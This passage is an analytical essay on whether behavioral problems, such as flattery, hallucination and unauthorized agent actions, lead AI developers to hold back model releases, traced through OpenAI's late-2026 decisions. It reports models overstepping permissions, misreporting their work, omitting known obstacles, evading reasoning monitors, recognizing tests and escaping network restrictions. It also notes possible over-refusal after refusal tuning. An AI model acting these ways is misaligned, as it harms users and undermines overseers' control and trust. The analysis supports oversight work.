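The European Union comes closest to a rule that could stop a release over behavior. Companies that have signed its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to release their most advanced models only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. One of the four risks the code singles out is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the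 code came out.

The code also lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model features that can contribute to systemic risk. So false statements and deception can count against a release, but only as part of a larger danger. Ordinary flattery probably isn't strategic enough to count as manipulation. One could argue that a chatbot that encourages delusions in enough people threatens public health, which the EU's definition of systemic risk includes. But the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so this argument would work mainly if the company itself accepted it.

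### Who should be able to block a launch

The best argument for outside enforcement is that a company can waive its own rule without telling anyone. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had described its fixes for sycophancy only in general terms, had not arranged independent verification of them, and had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases. OpenAI has since published many more test results, but not the scores a model must reach to pass.

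States also argue that the federal government has failed to act. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) refers to an "inexcusable federal vacuum". Donald Trump's executive order of the same month instead called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace 50 different state ones. A company can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's limit on flattery could in effect apply in all of them.

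A regulator would also have trouble defining flattery. The attorneys general describe sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of approval, for example by exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators". A tester who reads a warm reply to the man with the knitted phone covers can't tell from the text whether the model learned to be warm by exploiting those quirks. The attorneys general's definition of a delusional output is clear enough, but it covers every false statement, and no current model could pass a test that allowed no false statements.

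Regulators can be much more precise about dangerous situations. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports that 21 prosecutors asked AI companies for such safeguards in December 2026. The prosecutors want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user shows an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, and they don't want the user to be able to undo it by calling the conversation role play. Testers would still have to judge intent, but they could write a few hundred such conversations and count the failures. A legal limit on that behavior seems practical, unlike a limit on excessive praise.

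Outside approval could also keep a flawed model in service. Under Florida's request, OpenAI could presumably still have gone back to an older GPT-4o, but training a new version to flatter less would have needed approval. If each review took two months, users would wait that long for the fix. A regulator could exempt updates that only reduce a known harm, but few would qualify because most updates change other behavior too.

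A government could avoid both problems by making each company publish its own limits, report every exception and pay a penalty for breaking them, as SB 53 partly does for catastrophic risk. The regulator wouldn't have to define flattery, and a company could release a fix as soon as it met its own limit. But a company could set its limit so high that it never blocked a release.

State consumer laws may already allow a weaker version of this, because a company that publicly promises to block certain launches and then allows them may have deceived its customers. OpenAI's May 2025 promise set no threshold, so it is probably too vague to support such a case. These lawsuits would also give companies a reason to make their promises vague.

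## What was held back and what shipped in late 2026

OpenAI's May 2025 promise may be too vague for a court to enforce, but anyone can compare it with the company's later actions. In autumn 2026, OpenAI decided whether to launch four model updates that were worse in some respect than their predecessors. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released the other three.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month or two after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had designed the model to do harder tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex. On September 28, the company confirmed that it had canceled the release.

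The model was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task becomes difficult, and users would probably have noticed the improvement. But in tests it sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. It also failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done.

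The improvement and the faults may well be connected. Suppose a user asks an agent to complete a list of customers, and half the addresses are missing. A less persistent agent would return the list unfinished, but a more persistent one might find a password in an old email, log in to a supplier's system, copy the addresses and report only that the list is finished. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI needed to balance the model's persistence against unauthorized behavior.

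Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave no figures for either fault in the statements that news outlets quoted. In OpenAI's hacking test, the current model, GPT-6 Astra, never attacked the off-limits system, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, did so about half the time. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done so in 3% of runs, it would have been clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra but still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule that used the July model as its baseline would have let it through.

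OpenAI kept the underlying base model, which made the hold much cheaper than abandoning the project. Moon reports that the company planned to find the root cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, between 17 and 47 days later.

### The October 7 update

Nine days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI updated the models that most people use in ChatGPT. The free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna and answers that can include interactive visuals. The more expensive plans use GPT-6 Sol.

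GPT-6 Sol's length-adjusted HealthBench score was 53.2, against 57.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) had given GPT-5.6 Sol a lower score of 55.0, perhaps because OpenAI had tested a different version or used different settings. A company that allowed a fall of two points would have released the update based on the August figure (a fall of 1.8 points) but blocked it based on the October figure of 57.0 (a fall of 3.8 points).

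OpenAI also reported regressions on its tests for users under 18. It had first published such tests in August, using difficult conversations about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. It found no significant difference then between its new models and the GPT-5.5 versions it compared them with.

Outside testers found similar problems in the product as a whole. On October 7, the child safety group Common Sense Media published an assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, a mode OpenAI had introduced in August. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the group wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and that three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Before August, ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases, and the teen mode did so in 23%. References to a specific medical or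 mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

If the two sets of answers were independent, a ten-point gap in hotline numbers would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. The group also praised some of the teen mode's answers, such as its refusal to tell a test account the lowest number of calories to eat.

This decline happened before the October update. If OpenAI had compared the October models only with the August ones, it could have passed an update that was no better at giving out hotline numbers than the teen mode.

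### Luna on October 29

Three weeks later, OpenAI updated Luna again to make its answers shorter and less flattering, but the updated model made more mistakes. In April 2025, the company had released a model that flattered people because they liked it.

The average answer to a health question shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, according to Infobae (2026). Factual errors rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. These were probably the two counts OpenAI had used in August, wrong claims and responses with at least one error, each applied to three sets of prompts: conversations heavy with facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

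Shorter answers should have been less likely to contain an error. If 2% of claims are wrong, cutting a twenty-claim response by 12% lowers its chance of containing an error from about 33% to 30%. That chance would rise above 33% only if more than about 2.3% of the claims were wrong. So if the answers in the factual tests shrank as much as those in the health test, the remaining claims were noticeably less reliable.

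Luna also did worse on every version of HealthBench. The table adds the August scores of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it had replaced.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, October 7 | GPT-6 Luna, October 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

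OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The largest drop on October 29 was on the hardest questions, where Luna lost 4.4 points, about a sixth of its score.

On the main test, each of the two October updates lowered Luna's score by less than three points, but together they lowered it by 5.1. A company that allowed a three-point drop from the version in service would have passed both updates. If it had also compared each update with the August model, it would have stopped the second. The August scores come from a different card, so changes in how OpenAI ran the test could explain part of the difference. Luna still did better than the August model on questions for health professionals.

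Luna's factual error rates were still below the August model's, but the fall in its main HealthBench score looks worse against that baseline. A company can make most updates look acceptable if it is allowed to choose a different baseline for each measure.

A better argument for releasing the update is that blocking it would have left free users with a more flattering model. OpenAI had promised that problems with either hallucination or personality could block a launch, and this update improved personality but made hallucination worse. A company could reasonably accept a small increase in errors in exchange for a large reduction in flattery, but outsiders can't judge whether this tradeoff was worthwhile because OpenAI didn't publish exact figures for either.

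The company could perhaps have avoided the choice by training Luna further until it flattered users less without losing accuracy. It had just decided to retrain GPT-6.1 Astra.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

On November 17, OpenAI released the models that replaced the one it had shelved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work and 9 points higher on one of scientific work, in both cases at less than a third of the cost. On OpenAI's own test of long office projects, it gained 6.2 points while writing 22% less. OpenAI also cut its basic prices to developers by 20%.

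According to the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents' work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent asked to compare five suppliers might find one supplier's website down, recommend the cheapest of the other four and not mention the fifth.

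The models had also become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, which in thezvi's judgment partly solved the problem. The change may also have made the models refuse some legitimate requests, because a model that refuses more readily usually makes that mistake more often.

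GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so that people can stop it if it plans something harmful. OpenAI found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra and noted that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. That makes the finding less alarming, but a model that is better at evading monitors when told to could also evade them unprompted. thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value in the situations where it matters most.

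### The four decisions compared

| Update | What became worse | Gain on offer | Decision | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Overstepping permissions and misreporting its actions; no figures from Jain | Less "laziness" on difficult tasks | Held, September 28 | It "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Tests for users under 18; HealthBench: 57.0 → 53.2 (Sol), 53.3 → 50.4 (Luna) | New models, with interactive visuals in Luna | Released, October 7 | Sol's answers were too short for a reliable length adjustment |
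| GPT-6 Luna | Factual errors on six measures; HealthBench 50.4 → 48.2 | Shorter, less flattering answers | Released, October 29 | Factual errors stayed below the August level |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Omitting known obstacles; resisting jailbreaks; openness to monitoring (Astra) | Astra: 5.2 to 9 points on tests of work, at lower prices | Released, November 17 | Most alignment results matched GPT-6 Astra's, and it adjusted refusals |

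### Why one model was held

GPT-6.1 Astra's regression may have been larger, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without scores for it. Even with scores, it would be hard to compare a rise in unauthorized actions with a two-point drop in health advice, because there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

The kind of behavior is a more promising explanation. OpenAI doesn't block every increase in factual errors or every decline in honesty about an agent's work, or it would have held Luna on October 29 and GPT-6.2. It might treat the two Astra models' reporting faults differently, because GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done, while GPT-6.2 Astra left out what had gone wrong. But both faults can mislead a user who relies on the report.

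The difference was probably in what the agents did before they reported. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its permissions more than its predecessor and was also less truthful about its actions, and each fault makes the other more dangerous. If a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a week, and the agent oversteps in 2% of them and hides this half the time, the company won't know about 100 unauthorized actions a week. An agent that stays within its permissions but fails to mention an obstacle in one of every ten reports causes many more misunderstandings, though people can usually repair incomplete work.

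Jain's explanation supports this, since she mentioned scope and authorization before communication. So does the finding that GPT-6.2 roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on agentic work. But OpenAI held back only one model, which had both faults, and it might also have held back a model that overstepped but reported everything honestly, or one that stayed within its permissions but lied a lot.

OpenAI might also release a worse model if it can limit the harm in some other way. For example, it adjusted GPT-6.2's refusals and expanded its monitoring of what the models do. In August it applied an extra filter to GPT-5.6 Sol after the model differed significantly from its predecessor on a test of sexual content. Overstepping is harder to filter because each step may look legitimate. Logging in to a supplier's system, for instance, is a serious breach only if the agent lacks permission.

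But this doesn't explain the Luna update. OpenAI used the same safeguards as for the October 7 version, which covered misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. They don't protect a user who is told the wrong dose of a medicine. OpenAI didn't mention any other way to catch the additional factual errors.

Public pressure is the hardest explanation to assess. OpenAI had just told the New York Times that its agents had targeted websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Moon also lists earlier break-ins and more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images on photo-sharing sites. Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models the same day OpenAI announced the hold, and AI executives were to meet the president in Washington the next day. At that moment, it would have been reckless to release a model with a known tendency to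 exceed its permissions.

Yet OpenAI was also under pressure when it released GPT-6.2. California sued the company at about that time, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as saying that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". So pressure alone doesn't stop a launch. But in both months, people were mostly worried about agents breaking out of their limits. GPT-6.1 Astra did more of this, and GPT-6.2 apparently did not. Both explanations therefore predict the same decisions, and the documents don't show which is right.

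It may also have mattered that holding back GPT-6.1 Astra had little downside. Its predecessor was less than a month old, and OpenAI could retrain the same base model. But holding back Luna would have had little downside too, since the version in service was only three weeks old.

The decisions fit the weaker part of OpenAI's 2025 promise, to consider behavior formally before a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a behavioral problem can block a release. But if the company meant that any measured increase in hallucination would block one, the October 29 update broke that promise. Because OpenAI never set a threshold or a baseline, it can say that the increase was too small to count.

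### What OpenAI now requires

The day after it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI described its new requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees, and release to others, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It says it wants stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It also says these requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

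During research, OpenAI can't yet be confident that a model will behave well, so it depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models try to escape from these sandboxes so that OpenAI can find weaknesses before a model in training does. As a model gets more access to real systems, its alignment matters more.

The document also partly fills a gap in the 2025 promise, which named nobody to decide when behavior should block a launch. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions at each stage, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because OpenAI says only "may," it is unclear whether an update like Luna's would reach either body. Both have mostly dealt with severe risks, and a slight increase in factual errors might not seem to need their attention.

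OpenAI published guidelines for training AI models on September 29, a day after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It recommended that developers track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set "specific blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For example, a developer could halt training if a model wrote about being tested in more than 20% of its runs. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

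Holding back a model protects only the public, so the stages before release matter too. Jain says in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships. An agent can do damage long before it meets that bar. On September 20, a model that OpenAI was still training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor flagged the incident after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

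OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a large improvement, but a person or another system still has to notice the problem and give the order.

On November 24 the news site Axios reported that this internal stage might become permanent for some models (summarized in Exame, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that their companies' next models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control in internal tests. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside their laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about these discussions.

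OpenAI told Axios that its safety requirements could delay releases, but it had not stopped releasing models. On November 23, the day before the Axios report, it began offering ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation.

Blocking a model's release is only partly effective if the company still uses the model internally. It works well against flattery, because a flattering model that never reaches the public can't encourage anyone to stop taking medication. It works much less well against an agent that exceeds its permissions, because the agent can still reach the company's own systems and the rest of the internet. Anthropic likewise told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate the risks.

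### Holds at other developers

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using them. The suspension was not due to how the models behaved toward users. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the controls, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*.

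Anthropic's pause in November is more like OpenAI's hold, because it was partly meant to improve alignment. Anthropic also suspended some tests that gave models internet access. But the pause covered a whole generation of models, and Anthropic didn't claim that any particular candidate was more flattering or less truthful than the model it would replace.

Public announcements are a poor guide to how often developers block a model. OpenAI had to explain the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra because people expected the model in October. A company such as Google or Meta could reject a candidate because it flattered people too much, choose another version and never mention it. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, and the public learned about them only because employees talked to reporters. Outsiders therefore hear mostly about holds on large, widely expected models. A company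 can hold back a routine update to a free chatbot for a few weeks without anyone outside noticing, even though the update may affect more people.
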